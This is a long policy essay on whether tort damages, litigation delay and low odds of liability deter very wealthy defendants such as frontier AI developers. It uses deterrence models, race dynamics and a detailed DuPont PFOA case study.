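# Whether tort damages deter defendants too rich to be threatened by them

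## Tort law, its remedies and the size of the defendants

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue in a civil court. Car crashes and botched operations are familiar examples. Tort law compensates victims and also deters harm, because a company that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them. That reason looks weaker when the company is so rich that paying would hardly affect it. Several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now about that rich.

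Lawyers and policy researchers put some hope in lawsuits, partly because the United States regulates AI so little. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue that the prospect of adverse judgments and costly settlements can push developers towards safer practices. They would still choose regulation over tort liability if they had to pick one. The question here is whether that prospect still influences a firm that can easily pay.

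### When a developer has to pay

Negligence is the ordinary basis for a tort claim. Everyone has a duty, even without a contract, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. An AI developer owes this duty to strangers as well as customers if it could foresee the risk to them. The duty to strangers matters because much of the worry about AI concerns harm to third parties, who neither buy from the firm nor invest in it.

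The plaintiff, the person who sues, must show that the defendant took too little care and that this caused the injury. In a civil case, the plaintiff only has to show that this is more likely than not. Juries judge reasonable care partly by what the rest of the industry does. If most developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, skipping the tests becomes strong evidence of negligence, according to a 2024 primer from the research organisation RAND, as reported in barnoldlaw's blog post *AI Liability* (2024). Causation can be harder to prove. Someone whose bank password was stolen with the help of an AI model may never learn that the thief used AI, or which company's model it was.

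Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. US courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which researchers at an AI company prompt a model to write a sophisticated computer worm, to find out whether it can. The worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. In a negligence suit, the owners of those machines would have to prove that the company's containment was careless, whereas under strict liability they would only have to prove that the worm came from the company and did the damage.

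Judges would first have to add this kind of AI testing to the list, and they rarely add anything. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says he expects judges not to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

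Product liability covers injuries from defective products, whether the fault lies in the manufacture, the design or a missing warning. It mixes strict and negligence-like rules, though people often call it strict, and the mixture differs from state to state. Suppose instead that the company released its model without reasonable safeguards and a criminal used it to write the worm. A victim could then argue that the missing safeguards made the design defective. For that argument to succeed, a court would have to treat the model as a product, and as of 2024 US courts usually declined to treat software as one unless it was part of a physical object. The victim would also have to show that the company was liable despite the criminal's role. Many courts hold a company liable for enabling someone else's misuse if the misuse was foreseeable, but judges have varied widely in how broadly they interpret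 "foreseeable", and some have protected gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings.

### What a court can order

The usual remedy is compensatory damages, which compensate the victim for losses such as medical bills, lost earnings, pain, or the cost of repairing machines. A jury can add punitive damages, to punish and deter, when the defendant's conduct was much worse than ordinary carelessness, for instance when managers knew of a serious danger and ignored it.

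An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A judge might forbid the company from running more worm experiments until it repaired its containment. Disgorgement requires the defendant to give up what it gained by the wrong, regardless of what the victim lost. If a company saved $50 million by skipping a safety measure and its victims lost $2 million, disgorgement would cost it $50 million. Courts order disgorgement much less often than damages.

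A defendant's wealth does not affect compensatory damages. A corner shop and Google owe the same sum for the same broken leg, and doubts about whether damages deter rich defendants start from this fact.

### How a suit runs, and who brings it

A US suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and what the court should do about it. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. If the judge refuses, the parties go through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. A trial may follow, often before a jury, and the loser may appeal. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that many cases take several years from filing to final judgment, and some take decades.

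The parties can settle at any point, and they do in the great majority of viable tort claims. Litigation is expensive for both sides, and a developer facing a plausible claim also has to consider how a jury might decide. RAND's primer describes a strong financial incentive to accept even a costly settlement before the verdict. Verdicts therefore leave out most of what lawsuits cost companies.

In a state enforcement suit, a state attorney general sues a company for penalties and court orders, usually under a consumer-protection statute. This is not a tort case, because the state is the plaintiff and typically alleges that the company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, whereas an injured person would allege a breach of the duty of care. But it can affect the company in the same ways as a tort suit. The company may have to pay, hand over internal documents, endure bad publicity and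 change its product. It may also accept a consent judgment, which is a settlement that a court approves and can enforce as its own order. State enforcement suits therefore count as evidence about how rich firms respond to litigation, as long as they are not presented as tort cases.

*Meta's $17.1 billion settlement* (Hong, 2026) lists the big privacy and child-safety settlements of recent years, most of which were won by government plaintiffs. Texas alone obtained $1.4 billion from Meta in 2024 and $1.375 billion from Google in 2025. The $725 million that Meta agreed to pay Facebook users in 2023 came from private litigation. An attorney general can sue on behalf of all of a state's residents, while a bereaved family sues over one death. Even if Meta reacted to a billion-dollar state claim, that would be weak evidence that it would react to a family's claim.

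### How small an award looks from inside

Awards for a death vary enormously with the victim's earnings, the state and the jury. For illustration, suppose that a court awards a family $10 million in compensation, which is a round number and not an average.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of $26.5 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is about $12 million for every hour of the quarter, so the $10 million award would equal 50 minutes of profit and the Texas settlement nearly five days. Either would be hard to detect in the share price. When Alphabet published those results, its revenue and adjusted earnings fell short of forecasts and its shares dropped by 10% in after-hours trading, according to the Chinese news site ifeng's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026). Alphabet's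 earnings per share imply that it has about 12.3 billion shares, so the drop amounted to some $420 billion, or 42,000 awards of $10 million.

Profit is the wrong measure of the size of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because its losses are growing even though its quarterly revenue has reached about $17 billion (Deutscher, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, 2026). Investors gave it $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026) and nearly $2.2 trillion two weeks later (ABC Bourse, *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%*, 2026). Its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, total $900.9 billion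 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026).

Even the profitable firms have less spare cash than their profits suggest. Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the same three months, but it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It covered the gap by borrowing and selling new shares. Meta's investment also exceeded the cash it brought in, by $2.1 billion (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*). A $10 million judgment would still be easy to pay for a firm that can raise $41 billion from investors in a quarter, as Alphabet did. But a claim for tens of billions would compete for money with data centres, which managers care about.

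The table compares the same $10 million with the size of three developers. Yearly revenue is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four for Alphabet and Meta, and October's pace extended over a full year for Anthropic.

| Firm | Market value | Yearly revenue | Cash | Time to take in $10 million | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about $3.6 trillion (late October 2026) | about $510 billion | $42.3 billion from operations in one quarter | 10 minutes | Xinhua, Rijo, 凤凰网 |
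| Meta | $1.46 trillion (August 2026) | about $258 billion | $32.8 billion from operations in one quarter | 20 minutes | Hong, 杨 |
| Anthropic | nearly $2.2 trillion (December 2026) | about $81 billion | $81.3 billion raised in November | 65 minutes | EconoTimes, ABC Bourse, CBS News |

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, was worth $3.8 trillion on the day Anthropic listed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was still private then, so it had no stock market value.

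An award ten times larger, $100 million, would still equal less than two hours of revenue for Alphabet and about eleven hours for Anthropic. Some payments are large enough to show up in a company's accounts. Meta's settlement of up to $17.1 billion with 29 state attorneys general equals 1.17% of its market value, and the resulting charge reduced a single quarter's operating income, which Meta (2026) reported as $13.0 billion, by $9.9 billion. But that settlement resolved a state enforcement suit, and the payments run over ten years.

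### Too small to notice, too large to pay

People who say that damages cannot deter AI developers may mean either of two quite different things.

People who doubt that damages deter rich defendants may mean that the judgments are too small to notice. If a model contributes to one person's death, a court might order the developer to pay $10 million, and the developer might pay in full, compensating the victim's family. They doubt that anyone at the company would then change how it tests or releases models, because the sum is too small to show in the rounded quarterly accounts. A rich defendant, in this sense, is a firm whose likely judgments are small compared with its profits, cash and market value.

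Or they may mean that the harm is too large to pay for. A company cannot pay more than it has, so van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that damages give it no financial reason to guard against catastrophic harm beyond that amount. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. For example, a developer worth $2 trillion might have a model that could cause $5 trillion of harm. A precaution that would cut the harm to $3 trillion would save the public $2 trillion but save the developer nothing, since the lawsuits would ruin it in both cases.

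Depending on the accident, the same company can be too rich for damages to threaten it or unable to pay them in full. At $10 million a death, the cash that Anthropic raised in November would compensate the families of about 8,100 people. Its entire market value would cover 220,000 deaths on paper, but the shares would collapse long before the claims were paid. The ordinary theory of deterrence has the fewest problems in the wide range of harms between a single death and a catastrophe, where damages would hurt such a company badly but it could still pay them.

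As a developer grows, one of the two complaints gets stronger and the other weaker. A typical judgment becomes easier for the developer to ignore, but fewer disasters would cause more damage than it can pay for. RAND's 2024 primer warned that damages from a large enough accident could bankrupt an AI developer, but it would take a far larger accident to bankrupt Alphabet than a start-up. The complaints also call for different remedies. Tripling the damages might get the attention of a firm that ignores a $10 million judgment, but it would not increase what a bankrupt firm pays.

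Most suits now before the courts concern harm to individuals. Axios counts a dozen against OpenAI, with allegations including wrongful death and mental distress. Developers can pay claims of that size, which raises the question of why a firm that can easily afford the damages from an accident would spend money to prevent it.

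## Why wealth alone should not weaken damages, and when it does

A firm that could easily pay for an accident still saves money by preventing it, as long as prevention costs less than the damages it expects to pay. Economists who study tort law write this as a sum. The firm chooses the amount of care, x, that makes this total as small as possible:

c(x) + p(x) · D

A level of care x costs the firm c(x). The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as care increases, and the firm pays damages D if the accident happens. Its expected damages are p(x)D, assuming for now that courts hold it liable for every accident it causes. *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages* (Miceli and Stone, 2010) adds the firm's legal costs to the sum of its care costs and expected damages, but neither version includes the firm's wealth.

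Suppose a developer is about to release a model with a 2% chance of causing a $5 billion accident. Extra testing would cost $40 million and cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the developer's expected damages from $100 million to $25 million. The testing saves $75 million in expected damages, which is more than it costs, so a developer that wants to maximise profit would run the tests whether the company is worth $10 billion or $1 trillion.

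A firm's trillion-dollar value should not make $75 million in damages a weaker reason to spend $40 million on testing. The damages are only 0.0075% of the firm's value, but the cost of testing is an even smaller share. A manager who dismissed the damages as too small to matter would have to dismiss the cost of testing for the same reason.

The firm keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves. If a second round of testing cost $30 million and cut the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.1%, it would save $20 million in expected damages, so the firm would stop after the first round. Stopping there is also best for society if damages equal the harm, because the firm then weighs other people's losses as if they were its own. *Tort Damages* (Arlen 1998), a survey of the field, explains that this is why the standard model sets damages equal to the victims' loss.

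In this model, the judgment-proof firm is the one that takes too little care. A start-up worth $2 billion would skip the tests because they would save it at most 1.5% of that sum, or $30 million, which is less than they cost. The tests pay for themselves only if the firm is worth at least about $2.7 billion.

The formula assumes that the firm cares only about the average outcome. Most people would rather lose $10 for certain than face a 10% chance of losing $100, although the average loss is the same. The managers of a $10 billion firm might likewise fear an accident that would cost half the company's value enough to pay for the second round of testing too. The managers of a trillion-dollar firm would have much less to fear from the same accident. Wealth can therefore reduce care, but only from above the level the formula gives to about that level.

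Negligence law can strengthen the incentive to test. If courts consider the tests part of reasonable care, a firm that runs them pays no damages even if the accident happens anyway, so testing saves it the full $100 million. Damages of slightly more than $2 billion for the $5 billion accident would then justify spending $40 million on the tests. Arlen attributes this result to the economist Robert Cooter, but notes that the saving at full damages falls back to $75 million if courts can tell which accidents the tests would have prevented and award damages only for those.

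### Rich people and rich companies

Abraham and Jeffries (1989), in *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law*, criticised a long-standing rule that lets juries consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages, and concluded that wealth has no bearing on deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argued that deterrence ordinarily calls for more than compensation only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Compensatory damages are therefore enough to deter a rich firm that always pays for the harm it causes.

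Polinsky and Shavell gave their reasons most plainly in a 2006 brief to the US Supreme Court, filed with the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in support of the cigarette maker Philip Morris. They imagine someone who wants to destroy a neighbour's flower garden out of spite. The threat of paying $500 might stop a person of modest means, while a wealthy one might need to face $5,000, because a rich person will give up more dollars for the same pleasure. When the motive is money, wealth makes no difference, because anyone who would owe $200 in damages for lack of a $100 safety device should buy the device. Companies exist to make money, they argue, so a company's size doesn't change the calculation.

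The argument is weaker for individuals, even when the motive is money. Arlen (1992), in *Should Defendants' Wealth Matter?*, assumed that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Spending a dollar on care is therefore a smaller sacrifice for a rich person, while the injury it prevents is just as bad for the victim. If the law aims for the greatest total well-being, the rich should take more care than the poor, and higher damages could make them do so. Miceli and Segerson accepted this for negligence but concluded that under strict liability damages should not depend on wealth. Arlen also had doubts, because charging the rich more would discourage people from building up wealth, and courts would have to work hard to find out what each defendant owned.

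None of this applies easily to a company, because a company has no well-being and an extra dollar of profit is worth a dollar to its shareholders however much the company has already earned. Arlen's argument also concerns how much care rich people ought to take, so it does not show that ordinary damages fail to make them take ordinary care.

### Founders who want more than profit

The flower garden example applies again when one person controls a company and wants something from it besides money. Suppose a founder owns a developer outright and wants to be the first to build superhuman AI. Testing would cause a delay, which the founder would give up $50 million to avoid. Added to the $40 million the tests themselves cost, that makes $90 million, more than the $75 million they save, so the founder releases the model untested. Wealth does weaken damages in this case, because a founder with the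 same ambition and a tenth of the wealth might give up only $5 million to avoid the delay, and would run the tests.

One frontier developer, xAI, clearly has a controlling founder, Elon Musk. His rocket company, SpaceX, has acquired xAI, and he holds 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The votes come from a special class of shares. SpaceX warns investors in its prospectus that Musk can decide any matter that requires shareholder approval, including who sits on the board, as Fortune (2026) reported. The other shareholders would bear part of any damages, but they could not overrule him.

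That establishes his control but not his motives. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $4.69 billion. A founder with grand ambitions might accept such losses, but so might one who cared only about money and expected large profits later.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks that motives other than money are strong across the AI industry. Trout doubts that Musk or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, and the article recommends compulsory insurance for AI developers.

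That is only an intuition, but Trout also collects public statements by the heads of several developers that advanced AI could transform the world economy or end in catastrophe for humanity. Someone who believes this might well consider $75 million irrelevant. But the belief could either increase or reduce care. It might lead one executive to test far more than the expected damages justify, and convince another that the safest course is to finish ahead of less careful rivals.

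### Sums too small to reach senior managers

Polinsky and Shavell argue in the Cato Institute brief that a company that cares only about profit need not ignore awards too small to reach its senior managers. A grocery chain, for example, can have an assistant manager in each store check that freshly mopped floors aren't slippery. The floors can be perfectly safe even if the chief executive never thinks about them.

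Delegation works if the person in charge of the task can see the danger and has the authority to deal with it. A store's assistant manager can close an aisle for ten minutes, but an engineer who finds a worrying result in a safety test probably cannot postpone a flagship model, because a delay affects the whole company's revenue and its standing with investors. Senior managers probably make that decision. They can estimate the cost of a delay fairly easily, but estimating expected damages requires knowing the chance of an accident, and for a new kind of AI model that figure may be little better than a guess.

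A firm's employees also may not do what the firm wants. Arlen points out that making a firm pay for its employees' carelessness produces the right amount of care only if the firm can control how careful they are or make them bear the cost through their wages. She concludes that economists cannot simply apply the standard models to corporations, and need to better understand why corporations commit torts and how they respond to liability.

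How much the attention problem matters depends on the size of the risk. A competent legal department would raise a 2% chance of having to pay $5 billion with the board. A 1% chance of a single $10 million award is much easier to overlook. A $50,000 precaution that removed this smaller risk would be worth taking, since it would save $100,000 in expected damages, but an executive whose approval it needed might never hear of it. The attention problem is therefore most plausible for rare injuries to individuals and least plausible for the large accidents that most worry people who study AI risk.

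### What a race does to the sum

According to Trout, the simplest economic models predict that competition will not make firms careless towards strangers. In the testing example, a rival that skipped the tests would save $40 million but expect to pay $75 million more in damages. Its total costs would be higher, so it could not profitably undercut the careful firm.

That reasoning fails if customers go to whichever firm releases its model first. Suppose the tests take two months, during which the firm loses $60 million of sales to a rival. For simplicity, assume all of that would have been profit. Adding the $40 million for testing brings the total cost to $100 million. The tests still save only $75 million, so the firm skips them, even though it would have to pay in full for any accident.

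The tests would still be worthwhile for society. If the rival's model is just as useful and safe, the $60 million has only moved from one company to another, while $40 million of testing reduces the expected harm to the public by $75 million.

The table shows the total the firm should expect to pay or lose, depending on what its rival does. It assumes that the rival faces the same costs and risks, and that if only one of them tests, the other gains the $60 million.

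| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | $65 million | $125 million |
| Firm skips the tests | $40 million | $100 million |

Skipping the tests saves each firm $25 million whatever its rival does, so both skip them, and each expects to lose $100 million. If both tested, each would expect to lose only $65 million, so both would gain from a rule that forced them to test. Higher damages could also get them to test, but they would have to exceed $6.7 billion for a $5 billion accident. The table would be the same for two trillion-dollar companies as for two smaller firms, as long as they could pay the damages.

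*Innovation, tort law, and competition* (Baumann and Heine, 2013) reaches the same conclusion with a fuller model. Several firms choose how fast to develop a new product, and the first to launch gets the whole market. Working faster costs more, and it leaves less time to find defects, so the product is more likely to injure someone. Even if damages equal the harm, the firms launch too early, because each counts the profit it takes from its rivals as a gain.

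Baumann and Heine then work out how large the damages should be. As a multiple of the harm, the best level is

1 + (n − 1) · V / (e · H)

Here n is the number of firms, V is the profit each firm expects from taking part in the race, H is the expected harm from the product, and e is the percentage by which the chance of an accident rises when a firm works 1% faster. With a single firm the multiple is 1, which is ordinary compensation. With three firms and e equal to 2, damages should be twice the harm if V equals H, and eleven times the harm if V is ten times H.

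In Baumann and Heine's model, the product injures its buyers, but the finding that firms launch too early also holds when it injures strangers, because a firm liable for all harm pays the same amount whoever the victim is. They acknowledge that faster innovation may benefit other firms and later inventors, which would be a reason for lower damages.

The formula includes the money a firm hopes to win but not the money it already has. Investors value Anthropic at about 27 times its yearly revenue, which makes sense only if they expect it to earn far more in future. A developer with such prospects may give damages little weight because a delay puts so much future profit at risk, and this would be true even if it had almost no cash. Trout suggests that a shortage of cash can weaken deterrence further, since a start-up that falls behind may lose its backers and close, which is a more immediate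 danger than a lawsuit over an unlikely accident. A wealthy firm should face less of this pressure.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the speed of AI development comes from the race. In the model, three developers start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe caused by any one of them would wipe out the value of all three. They take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 months if a common rule set the pace that was best for the three together.

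Gan gives two main reasons for the difference. Each developer wants to win the contest, and each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. The contest accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing when the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and about 44% when it is 25%. Making developers pay for the harm they cause would address the danger they create for others but would not end the contest.

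These percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumption that racing developers spend half their computing power on research. The other motives in the model explain only a small part of that share, so Gan sets the strength of the contest high enough to explain the rest. The model can therefore show only what follows if developers race that hard, not whether they do.

There is some direct evidence of a race, but none of it measures the sales lost to a delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer risks losing market share to less cautious competitors if it delays a release for more testing. Trout cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,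 which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it does not limit how fast they develop AI and sets no penalties. A developer that signed it still gains as much as before by releasing first.

Competition can also lead developers to take more care, if customers notice the result. A chatbot that invents company policies annoys the businesses that use it, so a developer that fixes the problem wins sales. If the tests in the example attracted $20 million of new business, they would cost the developer only $20 million overall. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models competing firms, such as travel agencies, that build services on one developer's AI. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may still invest too little, because it cannot charge its customers for the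 full benefit of a safer model.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the risks customers give developers the least reason to reduce. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that quotes the right cancellation terms. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger write a computer worm, since the worm will probably damage someone else's machines.

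## How low odds, delay and managers' incentives weaken damages

So far the developer has paid for every accident it caused, and has paid at once. Real defendants often do neither. Some victims never find out who harmed them, others cannot prove it, and those who win may wait years for the money. Let q be the firm's chance of being held liable for an accident it has caused, t the number of years until it pays, and r the return it can earn on its money each year in the meantime. The firm then chooses the level of care that minimises

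c(x) + q · p(x) · D / (1 + r)^t

In the testing example, the tests cost $40 million and saved the firm $75 million in expected damages. If courts hold the firm liable for only one accident in three, the tests save it just $25 million, which is less than they cost, so the firm skips them.

Delay helps the firm because money earns interest. A firm that makes 8% a year can set aside $2.3 billion today and have $5 billion ready in ten years. A ten-year delay therefore cuts the saving from $75 million to about $35 million, which is also less than the tests cost. The table shows what the tests save at 8% when low odds and delay occur together.

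| Accidents for which the firm pays | Pays at once | Pays after 3 years | Pays after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $75 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| One in two | $38 million | $30 million | $17 million |
| One in three | $25 million | $20 million | $12 million |

With no delay, the firm skips the tests once its chance of being held liable falls below 53%. If liability is certain, it skips them once the delay exceeds about eight years. Negligence law helps offset delay but does little to offset low odds of liability. Under negligence law, testing can save the firm $100 million. That saving is still worth $46 million after a ten-year delay, but only $33 million if the firm pays for one accident in three.

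Wealth does not appear in this formula either, but it may weaken damages indirectly, because a rich firm can afford the lawyers, expert witnesses and appeals that lower the odds of paying (q) and lengthen the delay (t). Courts could in principle multiply damages to offset low odds and add interest to offset delay.

### DuPont's choice in 1984

DuPont, a rich and respected chemical company, had to decide whether to pay for a precaution when any lawsuit was far off and unlikely to succeed. From 1951 to 2013, its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. The plant released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills, and the chemical reached the local drinking water. Lawyers for the neighbours later obtained hundreds of thousands of internal documents through discovery. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*,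 used these documents to work out how the pollution would have looked to the company's executives as a business decision.

By the early 1980s DuPont's scientists knew that PFOA was toxic to animals, did not break down and built up in human blood. 3M, which supplied the chemical, reported in 1981 that the young of exposed rats had eye and nostril defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two of the babies had similar defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit. In 1984 it sent employees to collect tap water in nearby communities, and some samples contained PFOA.

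That May, the heads of nine business units met the chief toxicologist and legal and scientific staff at headquarters. They could stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate it before it escaped, or carry on as before. The business heads understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but feared for a very profitable product. DuPont carried on as before. The plant's emissions rose from about 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 87,000 in 1999, according to the campaign group EWG (2003).

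Shapira and Zingales converted the costs and benefits of these options into 1984 values.

| Item | Amounts | Yearly discount rate | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit that depended on PFOA | $100 million to $200 million a year until 2013, growing with inflation | 17.1% | about $1.1 billion |
| Incinerator | $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run | 5.6% | $18.8 million |
| Harm to neighbours' health | Extra cases of six diseases among 70,000 people, 1984 to 2013 | 5.6% | $369 million |
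| Penalties and settlements | About $474 million in 2005 and $670 million in 2017 | 9.8% | about $100 million |

The rate of 9.8% is what the US government paid on short-term debt in 1984. Shapira and Zingales used it for the penalties because they assumed the penalties would not rise and fall with the economy. They subtracted expected inflation of 4.2% for costs measured in constant prices, and added a risk premium for the profits. Their figure for health costs is deliberately low. It covers medical treatment and deaths, with each life valued at $3.6 million, but leaves out environmental damage and everyone who lived farther away.

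The incinerator was clearly worth buying from society's point of view, since it cost $18.8 million and the pollution did at least $369 million of harm. But DuPont stood to save only the penalties, worth $100 million in 1984, and only if it was caught. Buying the incinerator therefore made financial sense for DuPont only if the chance of paying those penalties was above about 19%.

### How a billion dollars became $100 million

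A dollar invested in 1984 at 9.8% a year would have grown to about $7 by 2005 and $22 by 2017. DuPont could therefore have covered the 2005 payments by setting aside $66 million in 1984, and the 2017 settlement by setting aside another $31 million, for a total of roughly $100 million. Shapira and Zingales describe this as a $1 billion sanction in 2017 being worth $100 million in 1984, but that is a simplification, because much of the money was due in 2005. A full $1 billion paid in 2017 would have been worth only $46 million in 1984. The incinerator would then have made financial sense only if DuPont had at least a 41% chance of having to pay.

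Faster payment would have changed the decision more than most increases in the penalty. Shapira and Zingales calculate that if every payment had come ten years earlier, the penalties would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have been worth buying if the chance of having to pay them was above 7.4%. If the payments had come twenty years earlier, the threshold would have been below 3%.

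Interest on the damages could have had the same effect without speeding up the courts. If a court adds interest at the rate the defendant has been earning, the defendant gains nothing by waiting. But most states cap this interest, and most courts award simple interest, which is paid only on the original sum. At 9.8% over 33 years, simple interest would multiply a debt by about 4, and compound interest by 22. To receive interest under Ohio law, which governed the individual trials against DuPont, the plaintiffs also had to show that they had been willing to settle and that DuPont had not. Shapira and Zingales recommend loosening the conditions and setting interest at the rate the company pays to borrow.

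DuPont's successors are still paying for this family of chemicals. In June 2026 Chemours, which took over the Teflon business in 2015, settled federal claims about pollution in three states at an estimated cost of $450 million, as Daly (2026) reported in *US says chemical maker Chemours to pay $450M*. In September Chemours, DuPont and Corteva settled with North Carolina for $455 million according to Claims Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026), or $590 million according to Law360's *DuPont, Spinoffs Ink Historic $590M PFAS Deal In NC*. The two settlements total about $1 billion, which is only $20 million when discounted to 1984 at 9.8% a year. Adding that amount would lower the threshold from 19% to about 16%, even if all of it had resulted from the 1984 decision.

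### Did the executives think they would get away with it?

Shapira and Zingales could not find out what odds the executives had in mind. They argue that the odds must have looked lower than 19%, because DuPont had to pay only after four unlikely events:

- The farmers who first sued, after their cattle died, had a family connection to Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies and knew how to search their files.
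- DuPont's staff, including one of its own lawyers, had written frankly about PFOA in personal emails, without realising that the company's servers kept copies.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to toxic chemicals to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. Few states allowed this.
- Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for an interview and a blood test. About 65,000 people took part, and an independent panel used the results to link PFOA to six diseases.

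If each event had a 50% chance and they were all independent, the chance of all four was 6.25%.

The weakest step in the study is its estimate of the chance that DuPont would have to pay, because it covers only the way this actually happened, and DuPont might have been made to pay in other ways. For example, a 3M employee had warned regulators about the chemical, and 3M then announced that it would stop making it. Another lawyer might have built a case on that. The events were not independent either, because a lawyer as determined as Bilott was more likely to think of the health study. In an early summary, Shapira and Zingales also cited 3M as a company that had escaped heavy liability for the same chemical, but 3M settled its own pollution claims for $850 million in February 2018, according to Chicago Booth's *When It Makes Sense to Pollute*.

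Shapira and Zingales have better evidence, which covers the whole chemical industry. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency let companies report risks late without facing full penalties, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. An executive in 1984 could reasonably have concluded that companies that kept quiet about risks rarely got caught.

The study also assumes that the executives foresaw the penalties exactly, which seems unlikely. According to Insurance Journal (2021), DuPont estimated in 2015 that some 3,500 PFOA cases would cost it at most $128 million, then settled them for $670 million less than two years later. Chemours, which had to cover the cost, accused DuPont of deliberately setting the estimate too low. If the estimate was honest, DuPont underestimated its liability even when the trials were about to start. Its executives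 in 1984 may therefore have expected the company to pay much less than it eventually did, which would have made polluting look even more profitable.

Shapira and Zingales also assume that an incinerator would have spared DuPont all the penalties, but the executives had reason to doubt that. According to a memo quoted by EWG, the consensus at the meeting was that the decisive issue was "one of corporate image, and corporate liability". The executives counted only the additional liability from then on, because they thought DuPont was already liable for 32 years of emissions. If the incinerator had prevented only half of the penalties, building it would have been justified only if DuPont had at least a 38% chance of having to pay.

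DuPont disputes that it made any such calculation. In a statement to Chicago Booth, it said it had believed in good faith that low levels of PFOA were harmless, and that juries had not heard the scientific evidence on whether PFOA caused the plaintiffs' diseases. Zingales called the statement highly misleading because DuPont had agreed to accept the independent panel's findings. The memo partly supports DuPont, because the officials at the meeting agreed that low levels posed no health hazard. But executives turned down their scientists' 1991 request to study the effects further and decided to wait until someone sued.

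The study makes a strong case that a company which foresaw everything could still have made money by polluting, but it does not establish that DuPont's executives reasoned this way. Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because people expected it to behave well, so the case shows that damages can fail to deter even such a company, but not how often they fail. The result also depends heavily on the high interest rates of 1984. At 9.8%, a company needs to set aside less than 5 cents for each dollar due in 33 years, compared with 27 cents at 4%.

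### Managers who don't pay

The calculation treats DuPont as one person who made the decision and paid the damages, but most of those in charge had left before the damages came due. By 2003, when serious press coverage of PFOA began, 19 of the 29 members of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no articles linking the other ten to the pollution. A manager who expects to leave in five years has little personal reason to worry about damages the company will pay in ten years.

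Managers' pay can widen this gap. In 1984 most of DuPont's directors belonged to a bonus scheme whose maximum payout depended on the company's earnings, and executives also held about 1.5 million share options. Shapira and Zingales take this as a sign that the directors wanted to maximise the company's value, but a bonus based on earnings also rewards short-term thinking. The incinerator would have reduced earnings immediately, while the first large payments were 21 years away. Share options would have corrected this only if the share price had reflected the future damages, which it could not, because investors did not know about the danger.

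Rewards for growth can have a similar effect in the testing example. Suppose a manager owns 0.001% of the developer and will get a $300,000 bonus if the model comes out this quarter, which the tests would prevent. As a shareholder, the manager would bear $400 of the cost of testing and gain $750 from the lower expected damages. Testing would therefore earn the manager $350 through the shares but lose them the $300,000 bonus.

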